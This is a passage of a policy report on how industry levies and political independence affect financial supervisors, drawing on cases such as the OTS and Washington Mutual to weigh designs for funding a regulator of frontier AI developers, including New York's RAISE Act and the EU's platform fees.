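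The study could test fee dependence only indirectly. State banking departments charge banks for supervision, while the Fed and the FDIC charge state banks nothing for examinations. Data on what each bank paid were unavailable, so the study used bank size as a proxy, since fees rise with assets. State examiners were about 30% more lenient, relative to federal ones, toward a bank one standard deviation larger. That would be expected if examiners favored the banks that paid the most, but a larger bank also employs more people, is harder to understand, and can more easily afford to change its charter and leave. The study does not determine which explanation is right.

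The view of regulatory capture in *Inconsistent Regulators* evidently changed between versions. An earlier abstract listed capture among the causes, and a summary of the research, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* (2012), explained that state departments may cater to banks because they rely on bank fees. The 2013 version reports no support for corruption as an explanation and leaves open whether fees matter, so anyone who cites this research as proof that levies cause leniency is relying on the earlier, weaker draft.

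Kisin and Manela's working paper *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014) examines the connection between funding and regulators' incentives in banking. Any test of that connection has to separate the effect of a bank's fee from the effect of its size, because almost every levy charges large firms more.

The FDIC is funded mainly by the deposit insurance premiums that banks pay, yet it was tougher than state banking departments when supervising the same banks. This complicates the simple argument that industry funding makes a supervisor lenient. The FDIC may have been tougher partly because banks cannot escape the premium by switching between state and federal charters, and because it has to pay depositors when a bank fails.

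### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Critics of industry funding usually point to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Congress created it in 1989, after a wave of savings and loan failures, to charter and supervise thrifts, which are savings banks that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. Like the OCC, it was part of the Treasury and was funded by assessments on the institutions it supervised. Thrifts made up only about a tenth of American deposit-taking institutions, so losing a large one would have cost the OTS substantial revenue.

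In 2007 Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved from the supervision of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve to that of the Office of Thrift Supervision by turning itself into a thrift. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on the official inquiry into the financial crisis, give two reasons for the switch. The OCC was looking more closely at Countrywide's property appraisals, and the Fed disapproved of its option adjustable-rate mortgages, which let borrowers pay less each month than the interest they owed. Changing a bank's legal form to get a different and usually more lenient supervisor is called charter shopping. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America.

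InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu* reports that Washington Mutual paid the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) more in fees than any other bank, supplying 12 to 15 percent of the agency's budget. Senator Carl Levin, who led the Senate investigation into the bank's failure, called this a clear conflict of interest.

According to the subcommittee's 2011 staff report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, OTS examiners repeatedly identified serious faults in Washington Mutual's lending, appraisals and risk management between 2004 and 2008. Each time, the bank promised to correct them but did not. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. This is forbearance, a supervisor's decision to delay or soften action against a firm it knows to be in trouble. The OTS also resisted, and at times impeded, the FDIC's attempts to examine the bank.

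Washington Mutual failed in September 2008 with about $300 billion in assets, the largest bank failure in American history. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken the bank over. Washington Mutual had been paying both the Office of Thrift Supervision and the FDIC, but the FDIC, whose insurance fund was at risk, wanted to examine the bank more closely.

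It is harder to say how far the fees caused the forbearance. The Senate investigators describe a wider culture in which examiners were frustrated that their superiors would not act, and officials treated banks as "constituents rather than arms-length regulated entities". The agency also did favors for thrifts that paid it less. In May 2008 one of its regional directors let IndyMac, a California thrift, count $18 million it had just received as capital held at the end of March, which kept its official capital rating high. IndyMac failed that July. Officials who believed the agency existed to help thrifts could have behaved the same way without any fees. The section on the supervisor's mandate discusses agencies that have to promote their industry.

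Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and its thrifts moved to the OCC and the FDIC in 2011. Supervision became stricter, but the former OTS banks increased their small-business lending by roughly 10%. Many of them now paid assessments to the OCC under much the same funding method as before, so the levy alone cannot explain the earlier leniency. But the OCC was much larger, and no former thrift could threaten its budget as Washington Mutual could have threatened the OTS's. Federal thrifts also no longer had the option of a specialist federal supervisor.

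### What an agency loses when a bank leaves

Countrywide was an extreme case, but research that Agarwal and colleagues review suggests that other banks also look for softer supervisors by changing charters, merging, or moving their place of incorporation. They also found that a bank's decision to enter or move to a state was related to how lenient that state's examiners were. Defenders of competition between regulators say it lets banks escape an overbearing regulator and gives agencies a reason to drop pointless rules.

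Charter changes were fairly rare among the banks in the sample. But a bank can benefit from the option to switch even if it never does, and when large banks do switch, they can change an agency's income considerably. Around 2004, JPMorgan Chase, HSBC and Bank of Montreal's American subsidiary moved more than $1 trillion in assets from state to national charters. This raised the OCC's income by about 15%, and the states they left lost the corresponding fees.

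The OCC's fee schedule shows how this could affect a supervisor's decisions. A bank with a bad rating pays a surcharge, so a downgrade brings in more money as long as the bank stays. Let F be the bank's normal fee, s the surcharge as a share of it, and p the chance that a downgrade drives the bank to another supervisor. Then

expected income after a downgrade = (1 − p) × (1 + s) × F

A downgrade raises the supervisor's expected fee from a bank only if the bank's chance of leaving, p, is less than s / (1 + s), where s is the surcharge as a share of the fee. For a $30 billion bank whose rating falls from 2 to 3, the surcharge is 50%, so the expected fee rises unless the bank has more than a one-in-three chance of leaving. For a $2 trillion bank, the surcharge is only about 6.4%, and a 6% chance of leaving cancels the gain. The real thresholds are lower, because the surcharge ends when the rating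 improves, while a bank that has left may never return.

An agency whose leaders worry about income has a financial reason to be strict with banks that cannot leave and careful with very large banks that can, although presumably no OCC examiner does this calculation before rating a bank. A levy like the PRA's, which starts from a fixed budget, weakens this incentive because the agency loses no income when a bank leaves.

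In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress generally barred a bank under a formal enforcement order from switching between a state and a national charter unless its new supervisor has a plan to deal with the problems and its old one does not object. Healthy banks can still switch, but a troubled bank can't do so to escape an existing order. The rule does not stop a bank that expects an order from switching before it is issued, and Countrywide may have expected one.

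### When legislators control the money

The best evidence against appropriations comes from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. In 1992 Congress gave the two companies their own supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). They paid its costs, but the agency could spend only what Congress approved each year. Neither company could move to another supervisor, so both concentrated on influencing Congress, and they spent more than $160 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008.

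OFHEO was supposed to write a rule by the end of 1994 on how much capital the companies needed for the risks they took, but it did not finish until 2001. OFHEO later reported that when it began to investigate Fannie Mae's accounting, the company's lobbyists sought language in a spending bill that would have reduced the agency's appropriation until a new director took over. The company was trying to use the yearly vote to punish its supervisor for the investigation, as critics of appropriations fear firms will do.

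In July 2008 Congress replaced OFHEO with an agency that can bill the companies without a yearly vote. The reform came too late. The government had to take control of both companies that September and eventually put about $190 billion into them. More money alone would not have prevented this, because Congress had also written very low minimum capital requirements into law, which OFHEO could not raise.

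The CFTC is an example of more gradual underfunding. The Dodd-Frank Act gave it the job of overseeing the enormous swaps market, which had helped to spread the financial crisis. For fiscal 2012 the president asked Congress for $308 million for the agency, and it received $205 million. For fiscal 2014 he asked for $315 million, and it received $215 million. The SEC was also underfunded. In fiscal 2013 it examined only about 9% of the investment advisers it oversaw, although its trading fees could have covered a larger budget at no cost to taxpayers.

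Industry lobbying only partly explains these budgets. Many members of Congress opposed the Dodd-Frank Act on principle, and general spending limits held down other agencies' budgets too. Whatever the reason for it, a shortage of supervisors can leave banks in worse condition. If the Federal Reserve had entered 2007 with the supervisory resources it had in 2014, distress among the banks it supervised would have been an estimated 10% lower during the crisis.

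A levy does not prevent firms from lobbying. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that American banks that lobbied had a 12% higher default risk than banks that did not, and earned a much lower return on assets. This may be because riskier banks had more reason to lobby, but the finding still makes it harder to believe that lobbying mostly gives officials useful information.

The CFTC depends on a yearly budget vote, and its small budget meant less supervision of every firm it oversaw, including firms that would have preferred a competent regulator. By contrast, when a large bank threatens to change its charter and take its fees to another supervisor, the threat protects mainly that bank.

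### The levy, the power to leave and the power to set the amount

The SEC is a useful comparison because it once supervised large financial firms and would have lost no fees if they had left. From 2004 it ran a voluntary program, funded through its appropriation, for the parent companies of the five biggest independent investment banks, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns. The agency's inspector general later found that staff had noticed many warning signs at Bear Stearns but had done little about them. In 2008 Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch sold themselves, Lehman went bankrupt, and the other two became bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. When SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the program that September, he said that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened it.

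The table sets this program beside the other supervisors.

| Supervisor | Source of money | Could a firm leave? | Who set the amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State banking departments | Bank fees | Yes, by changing charter | Varied by state | Softer than federal examiners at the same banks |
| OTS | Thrift fees | Yes, by changing charter | The agency | Long forbearance at Washington Mutual |
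| FDIC | Insurance premiums from banks | Only by giving up insured deposits | The agency, within the law | Tougher than states at the same banks |
| OFHEO | Fees from two companies | No | Congress, yearly | Capital rule almost seven years late; budget under attack |
| SEC investment bank program | SEC appropriation | Yes, at will | Congress, yearly | Little action on warnings at Bear Stearns |

The lenient supervisors had different sources of money, but the firms they supervised nearly always had some leverage over them. Firms supervised by the state departments, the OTS or the SEC program could leave. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could not leave OFHEO, but they could try to influence Congress's yearly vote on its budget. The FDIC also took money from banks, but banks could not easily leave it and Congress did not vote on its budget. Five agencies are too few to prove anything, and the FDIC's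 direct interest in preventing failures may matter more than how it is funded. Still, these cases suggest that a levy is dangerous mainly when the firms paying it can withdraw the money or influence the total.

On this reading, a levy on AI developers would be safest if the law made it compulsory, gave every developer the same supervisor, and gave developers no control over the size of the supervisor's budget. The last condition is harder to meet when an industry has few firms. OFHEO supervised only two firms, which were rich enough to lobby on a scale that a typical bank could not attempt, and the leading AI developers are even richer.

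### Are credit ratings a fair comparison?

Nguyen and colleagues use a different precedent, the credit-rating industry, which they consider the closest analogy to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. In that industry, the company that issues a bond pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to judge how risky the bond is. In the years before 2008, the agencies gave their highest rating to thousands of securities made from mortgages. They later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006.

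The evidence that payment by the issuer affects bond ratings is unusually good. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors for corporate bond ratings until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's did the same, its ratings rose to Moody's level, and the increase was concentrated in bonds expected to bring in larger fees or with weaker credit. This comparison comes much closer to isolating the effect of who pays than any of the research on state bank examiners.

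A bond issuer chooses its rating agency as well as paying it, and can take its next bond elsewhere if it dislikes the rating. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. All three agencies charged issuers, so the change came from issuers having more choice.

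The comparison therefore fits only some AI proposals. A bank that pays the PRA cannot choose a more lenient supervisor, and neither could a developer under a single compulsory one. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, however, the largest developers would choose their own examiners, giving them much the same leverage that bond issuers have over rating agencies. Examiners could lose their licenses, a stricter condition than rating agencies faced before 2008, but only if a government official noticed the problem and was willing to act.

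### Competing private regulators for AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes creating this kind of competition deliberately. The government would authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers, and these bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Developers that chose to take part would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect them from certain lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

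Ball proposes this mainly because he doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He also thinks nobody yet knows the best way to oversee frontier AI, so it would be better to try several approaches at once. This is an advantage over a single supervisor, which might settle on a bad method and keep it for decades. The certification would cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses only internally, because a definition based on particular models would soon be out of date.

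His proposal includes safeguards to keep the private bodies from competing by demanding less, and the government would oversee these bodies as well as authorize them. Participation is voluntary, but a developer that left the system altogether would face ordinary liability again, so it would have more to lose by leaving than the investment banks in the SEC's program did.

The history of bank charters suggests that the greater danger is developers switching between private certifiers. A developer that moved to a more lenient certifier would keep its legal protection, much as Countrywide kept its insured deposits when it moved to the OTS. The government would have to make such moves difficult. It could forbid a developer to switch while a serious finding remained open, as the Dodd-Frank Act does for banks under enforcement orders, and require the old certifier to give its files to the new one.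 If a certifier lost its authorization for laxity, its clients could lose their protection too, which would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient certifiers. Developers could also pay their fees into a common pool distributed by the government, so that a certifier would not lose income as soon as it displeased a client.

Without rules of this kind, the small number of developers would make the problem worse than it was in banking. Washington Mutual supplied at most 15% of its supervisor's budget. If a dozen developers of equal size split evenly among four private regulators, each regulator would get a third of its income from each client.

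## How would a levy on AI developers work?

New York has already enacted a levy on AI developers. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets up an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and makes the largest developers pay for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an early version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley Rein. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

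### The New York assessment

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to pay if it has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding the levy by putting its AI research into a subsidiary that sells nothing. Moving the company's legal home doesn't help either, because the act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. Unlike a bank, which can switch regulators by changing its charter, an AI developer could leave this regulator only by keeping its models out of the state.

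Under the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little pays nothing. It must still report serious safety incidents, and its larger rivals pay for the reviews that the office must then carry out.

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law on registration, covers the levy in one sentence. DFS is to assess large developers "in pro rata shares" for the full cost of running the scheme, including overheads. The legislature did not specify what the shares should be proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and eight developers had to register, equal shares would be $1.25 million each. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.0003% for Alphabet, Google's parent, which took in roughly $400 billion in 2025. If shares were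 based on total revenue, Alphabet and a few other giants would pay nearly the whole cost.

DFS could copy its method for insurers. State law requires it to divide the cost of supervising them in proportion to the premiums they collect in New York, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The nearest equivalent for AI would be each developer's sales to New York customers. The office could use its rulemaking power to set the formula before it sends the first bills.

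The RAISE Act sets no budget for the AI office. New York's constitution forbids spending from any state fund without an appropriation, so lawmakers vote on what the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) may spend, even though the firms it supervises provide the money. The AI office will therefore be in much the same position as the SEC. Levy money can also fund unrelated programs. DFS has said that some of its assessment revenue goes to firefighter training, newborn health screening and children's vaccinations. The RAISE Act limits the AI assessment to the cost of administering the act, which should make such spending harder.

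The developers will fund an office that mostly reads the reports they submit. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every three months, summarize any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office can ask for more by rule, such as follow-up information after an incident. From 2028, it must also report every year to the governor and the legislature. But it has no express power to inspect a developer, demand its files or delay a release. It therefore isn't yet a supervisor like those in banking, though the legislature could later add an examiner's powers without changing how the office is funded.

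The office is still very small. Its first full-time employee, named in September, was a deputy director who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce state AI laws (EconoTimes, 2026; StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). It is unclear whether the levy will help pay for that unit.

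The consequences of refusing to pay are also unclear. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without paying its share, but the only specific penalty for late payment is "an amount equal to the assessments owed". If DFS can collect that on top of the original bill, a developer that refuses to pay would owe twice as much. If the penalty is just the original debt, a developer loses little by waiting for an order to pay. The state could presumably ask a court to enforce the ban on operating, but cutting off a widely used model over an unpaid invoice would be drastic.

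The levy also depends on the act surviving federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court (The Next Web, 2026). In April 2026 the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal government intervenes in case seeking to invalidate Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Spangler quotes a White House official's complaint about "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" but mentions no suit against New York. Congress could do more damage than the courts, because a federal law suspending state rules on AI development, like the House draft of June 2026, could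 stop the payments altogether.

### What should the fee depend on?

A legislature designing a national levy would have to choose a charging base, which New York left open. The four obvious options are revenue, spending on computing power, the computation used in training, and the hours that supervisors spend on each company. A volatile base would change each company's share of the levy. It would also change the agency's income if the agency fixes its rates, as the OCC does, rather than dividing a fixed budget among companies, as the PRA does.

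Revenue is easy to audit and grows with a company's ability to pay, but it is hard to decide which revenue should count. Under a levy on total revenue, Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, would have paid about thirty times as much as OpenAI in 2025, although examining the two would probably take similar amounts of work. Charging only AI revenue is fairer, but Alphabet would then have to estimate how much of Google's search income comes from its AI models, and it would have an incentive to estimate low. A levy based on revenue also charges new companies little, perhaps too little, since a laboratory with no product may be training a model that needs close attention.

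Spending on computing power measures a developer's activity better than sales do, because it includes computing for models that the company uses only internally. Large data centers are also hard to hide. But Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centers, so much of its computing has no market price on which to base a levy, and the law would have to assign one. A new developer would pay the levy before it had earned anything, though the amount would be small beside its other costs. Thomas similarly thinks the cost of joining his proposed body would be trivial next to the cost of frontier-scale computing.

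Training computation is a good basis for deciding which developers owe the levy, but a poor one for setting how much they pay. If a company trained one very large model in 2027 and spent 2028 refining it, its fee would jump and then collapse. A charge per operation would also reward distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one and gets much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. Thomas would use a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide who belongs to the body he proposes, but concedes that the number measures the scale of training and not what the model can do.

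Charging by the hour would match each fee most closely to the work involved, but it would also penalize candor. A developer that reported a worrying test result would get more examiners and a larger bill, so it might report less next time. The supervisor could also raise its income by sending more examiners. And a small entrant with one dangerous model could owe more than a large developer with ten low-risk ones.

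AI revenue and computing expenditure therefore look like the better bases, provided the agency uses them only to divide a budget it has already fixed. Averaging each company's figure over three years would smooth out sudden jumps. The larger problem is that very few companies would pay the levy, whichever base the agency chose.

### A $200 million supervisor with five payers

Suppose a national supervisor costs $200 million a year and five developers pay for it in proportion to their AI revenue. The revenues in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. They add up to $200 billion, so each developer pays 0.1% of its AI revenue.

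| Developer | AI revenue | Fee | Share of budget | Fee if A leaves | Fee with a flat $10 million charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 billion | $80.0 million | 40% | none | $70.0 million |
| B | $50 billion | $50.0 million | 25% | $83.3 million | $47.5 million |
| C | $40 billion | $40.0 million | 20% | $66.7 million | $40.0 million |
| D | $20 billion | $20.0 million | 10% | $33.3 million | $25.0 million |
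| E | $10 billion | $10.0 million | 5% | $16.7 million | $17.5 million |

Developer A provides 40% of the budget, while Washington Mutual never provided more than about 15% of its supervisor's budget. If Developer A left, the supervisor would be $80 million short. It could bill the other four developers for the shortfall, but each would then owe two-thirds more, and all four would have a new reason to lobby for a cheaper supervisor.

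A company of this size is unlikely to give up the American market to save $80 million. It is more likely to stay, dispute the invoice and pay nothing until a court decides. This could be worse for the supervisor than a departure, because A would still owe the money and the other developers could reasonably refuse to cover a debt that A might eventually pay.

Changing the formula reduces the largest developer's share only a little. In the last column, every developer pays a flat $10 million plus a part of the remaining $150 million in proportion to its revenue. A's share falls from 40% to 35%, but the smallest developer's fee rises by 75%. Even if all five paid the same, each would supply 20% of the budget. With n payers, no formula can bring the largest share below 1/n.

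### Charging the sellers of computing power

Thomas tries to solve this problem by spreading the cost more widely. He would charge the companies that sell computing power and expect them to pass the cost on to all their customers. The charge would then cover any use of American servers to run foreign models or open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. A levy on developers would miss many of these models, since there may be no American company to bill. Spreading the cost would also leave any single developer with less financial influence over the regulator. His proposed industry-run body would set its own budget, subject to approval by the government agency above it, and the statute would set a minimum and maximum charge as percentages of computing expenditure.

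The rate is the budget divided by the total spending that the law covers. Thomas does not estimate that total, so this example assumes $400 billion a year. A $200 million budget then needs a charge of 0.05%. (If the law covered only $100 billion, the charge would be 0.2%.) The example also assumes that the five developers buy half of this computing power, in proportion to their revenues, and that thousands of other customers buy the rest. Developer A then bears $40 million of the cost, half as much as before, and its share of the budget falls to 20%. B bears $25 million, C $20 million, D $10 million and E $5 million, and the other customers bear a total of $100 million. A hospital that spends $1 million a year on computing would pay $500.

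But the sellers of computing power would send the money to the regulator, and there are few large sellers. If the biggest had 35% of the market, it would owe $70 million, almost as much as A owed under the levy on revenue, and it could withhold payment just as A could. The sellers also have interests in AI development. Google builds frontier models, Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. Thomas's levy spreads the cost widely but does much less to reduce the risk that one company stops paying.

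A charge on sales of computing power would also miss companies that supply their own. If Meta trains a model in its own data center, there is no sale to charge. The law would have to treat Meta as its own customer and put a value on the computing power. Otherwise, every developer that could afford to build a data center would have another reason to do so. Training abroad would also escape the charge, unless the law covered foreign-trained models with American users.

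Thomas wants the statutory limits to prevent both underfunding and unchecked growth. If the limits were 0.03% and 0.08% of spending, a levy on $400 billion could raise between $120 million and $320 million. The minimum would protect the regulator from a hostile agency that refused to approve a proper budget. But if spending doubled, the minimum would rise to $240 million, more than the $200 million the regulator needs. If spending halved, the maximum would fall to $160 million, leaving the regulator $40 million short at a time when developers might well be cutting their own safety teams. A minimum set in dollars and raised with wages would give the same protection without depending on how many data centers companies build.

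### Should industry pay for writing the standards?

Thomas would let industry money pay for everything the private body does, and New York's levy also covers all the costs of administering its act, including the cost of any rules the office writes. Nguyen and colleagues want industry money to pay only for shared testing tools, which would make different evaluators' results comparable. Companies could fund these tools through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. The proposal also calls for protected funding for assessments of privacy and other rights, since the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies feared.

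If the agency spent $30 million of its $200 million budget on writing standards, taxpayers or foundations would pay for that work and the levy would raise the other $170 million. Developer A's fee would fall to $68 million, still 40% of the levy. A could do less damage by not paying, because testing would suffer but the people writing the standards would keep their salaries.

The main reason to doubt the proposal is that neutral money has its own weaknesses. If it comes from a yearly appropriation, a legislator who dislikes a standard can try to cut the $30 million, and a government shutdown could furlough the authors. Because the sum is small, Congress could approve several years of funding at a time, which would reduce some of this risk. If the money comes from a foundation, the foundation can lose interest, or its donor may have made a fortune in AI.

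The choice of testing tools can also shape the standards. If the available software can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack but not whether it deceives its overseers, the standards will tend to concentrate on cyberattacks. Companies that pay for the tools, and whose engineers help build them, would therefore have considerable influence over what anyone could require.

A developer that must pay a fixed levy regardless of the standards has much less influence over them than a bond issuer has over its rating agency. Funding from outside the industry would still be useful for winning acceptance abroad. Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the arbiter of international standards, and a compulsory levy might not reassure them.

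### Europe's fee on very large platforms

The European Union already charges a handful of technology companies a compulsory supervisory fee. Under its Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 43 requires the Commission to charge each of them a yearly fee for this work and to report the total to the European Parliament and the member states (European Commission, 2025).

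The Commission estimates its costs and divides them among services according to their average number of monthly users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year, and the Commission charges any excess to the other providers. The fee therefore depends on both user numbers and whether the company made a profit (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Meta and TikTok sued over their first bills, objecting that the method let loss-making rivals with large audiences pay nothing while profitable companies made up the difference, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. The user counts also caused trouble. The EU General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) records that the Commission had relied in particular on two outside data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, and had put its method in an annex to the November 2023 decision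 that fixed TikTok's fee.

On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions against Meta and TikTok but temporarily kept their effects in place, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025). SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* explains that the Commission made an error of form by not putting its method for counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The Commission had at most twelve months after the judgments became final to correct this. The judges found no error in the duty to pay itself, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

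According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court accepted that the Commission could use one common method for counting users. But it did not decide whether relying on outside data was fair, as Tar and Newman (2025) point out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*. By March 2026 Meta and TikTok had gone back to court, and Google, Amazon and the adult site Stripchat had filed their own actions. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) lists the user counts and the Commission's use of profits from the whole corporate group among their complaints.

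The fees are tiny for companies of this size. Meta estimated its 2024 fee at €11 million, according to Brussels Signal. That is 0.05% of €22 billion, which is close to the whole Meta group's profit in 2022, so Meta was probably paying the maximum. A company that will go to court twice over 0.05% of its profit would surely contest the $80 million that developer A owes.

New York can still avoid the Commission's mistake by putting its formula into a published rule before it bills anyone. The EU's ceiling on fees would be a poor model because it is based on profit. Several AI developers have had years of heavy losses, and such a ceiling would exempt them however many people used their models. If developer A made a loss, the other four would owe the same amounts as if A had left. At the EU's rate, a $200 million levy would also require the payers to have combined profits of at least $400 billion.

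### Making the money safe with few payers

The European case also shows how to keep one lawsuit from depriving a supervisor of its funds. Because the court left the fees in force, the Commission did not have to refund them while it corrected its method. A statute could go further and require every developer to pay in full before challenging a bill, with a refund and interest if it wins, so that a suit by Developer A wouldn't interrupt the examiners' salaries.

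A reserve would cover any losses that rule failed to prevent. TikTok's case took about twenty-one and a half months from the Commission's decision to the judgment. If A withheld $80 million a year for that long, the supervisor would lose about $143 million, or nearly nine months of its budget. It could build a reserve that size by adding 10% to every bill for seven years, or Congress could provide the money at the start. The law should cap the reserve, because a large surplus would make it easy for the supervisor to please the industry by lowering fees.

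Fixing the agency's budget for three or five years would make it harder to punish the agency for a particular investigation, as Fannie Mae's lobbyists tried to do to its regulator through the yearly budget vote. But a fixed budget could fall short if the number of models to test, or the pay of the specialists who test them, doubled within the period. The agency could be allowed to request more money partway through, publicly and with reasons, while nobody could cut its budget until the period ended.

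A body outside the supervisor, such as the Treasury or a public auditor, could also calculate each developer's share of the levy from audited accounts. An examiner then couldn't offer a lower fee to a developer that complained. The Commission's experience with outside data firms suggests that hiring a third party does little by itself, and that the law must also specify what that party should count.

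The duty to pay should depend on what a company does, not on its legal form, to prevent the kind of escape Countrywide made. New York's approach of counting affiliates and covering any model used in the state is a good start. Under a national version, a developer could avoid the levy only if it stopped serving American customers.

Fines should go to the general treasury, as most of the PRA's do. The case for this is stronger than in banking because so few developers would pay the levy. A single $100 million fine on developer A would pay for half a year of supervision, so an agency that kept its fines would have an obvious motive to find fault. If the agency instead used the money to lower the next year's levy, as regulators sometimes do, A's four competitors would benefit directly from the fine, and A would probably raise this on appeal.

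## Does independence from politicians improve supervision?

A secure levy prevents politicians from influencing a supervisor through its funding, but they can still appoint a compliant head, dismiss a difficult one, veto its rules, or call the supervisor about a particular firm. The usual argument for preventing such interference comes from central banking. Since the late 1980s, many governments have let officials they cannot instruct set interest rates, and economists have a well-developed theory of why that helps.

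### Time inconsistency

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the theory in 1977. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement, a problem now known as time inconsistency. In one of their examples, a government would like to keep people from building houses on a flood plain by promising never to build flood defenses there. But once the houses exist, defending them may be cheaper than letting them flood, and people build because they can foresee this.

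Robert Barro and David Gordon applied the idea to inflation in 1983. Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and employers and unions set wages accordingly. The government can then let inflation rise to 5%, which makes labor cheaper in real terms and creates jobs for a while. But workers learn to expect this and ask for 5% raises in advance. The country ends up with 5% inflation and no more jobs than it would have had at 2%. An official who doesn't have to win the next election has less reason to break the promise, so people are more likely to believe it.

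*Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?* (Quintyn and Taylor, 2004) argues that politicians are similarly tempted to keep failing banks open, because closing a bank is immediately unpopular, while the cost of keeping it open comes later.

Suppose a bank is insolvent, and closing it today would cost the deposit insurance fund $1 billion. If it stays open another year, there is a 25% chance it recovers and costs the fund nothing, and a 75% chance the loss grows to $1.6 billion. The expected cost of waiting is 0.75 × $1.6 billion, or $1.2 billion, so closing the bank now saves $200 million on average.

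Now suppose a minister makes the decision six months before an election. Closing the bank would put its staff out of work and anger its borrowers while voters are paying attention. Suppose also that the minister would rather see the fund lose $300 million than take that blame, but that the blame would hardly matter after the election.

| | Close now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the fund | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |
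| Cost as the minister sees it, before the election | $1.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cost as the minister sees it, after the election | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion |

The minister waits before the election and would close the same bank after it.

The larger damage comes from the risks other banks take once they expect to be kept open too. Say a bank's owners can run it safely, which is worth $100 million to them, or gamble, which has an even chance of making the bank worth $180 million or leaving it insolvent. If they expect the government to close insolvent banks promptly, the gamble is worth only $90 million, so they run the bank safely. If they expect to stay open, a failed gamble still leaves a 25% chance that the bank recovers and is worth $100 million. That adds 0.5 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $12.5 million, which raises the gamble's value to $102.5 million, so they take it. The government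 would have been better off with a believable promise to close insolvent banks, and a supervisor who never faces voters can make that promise more easily than a minister can.

### Where the comparison with central banks weakens

The public can compare inflation with a central bank's 2% target every month, but bank supervision has no comparable measure. A year without bank failures may reflect good supervision or a booming economy, and the failures that examiners prevent don't appear in the statistics. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, suggest this is one reason governments have been slower to give independence to supervisors than to central banks. Another is that supervisors' decisions have more visible losers, such as a family that cannot get a mortgage because of a limit on risky lending. Sowerbutts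 (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) judged supervisory independence inadequate in 80% of countries.

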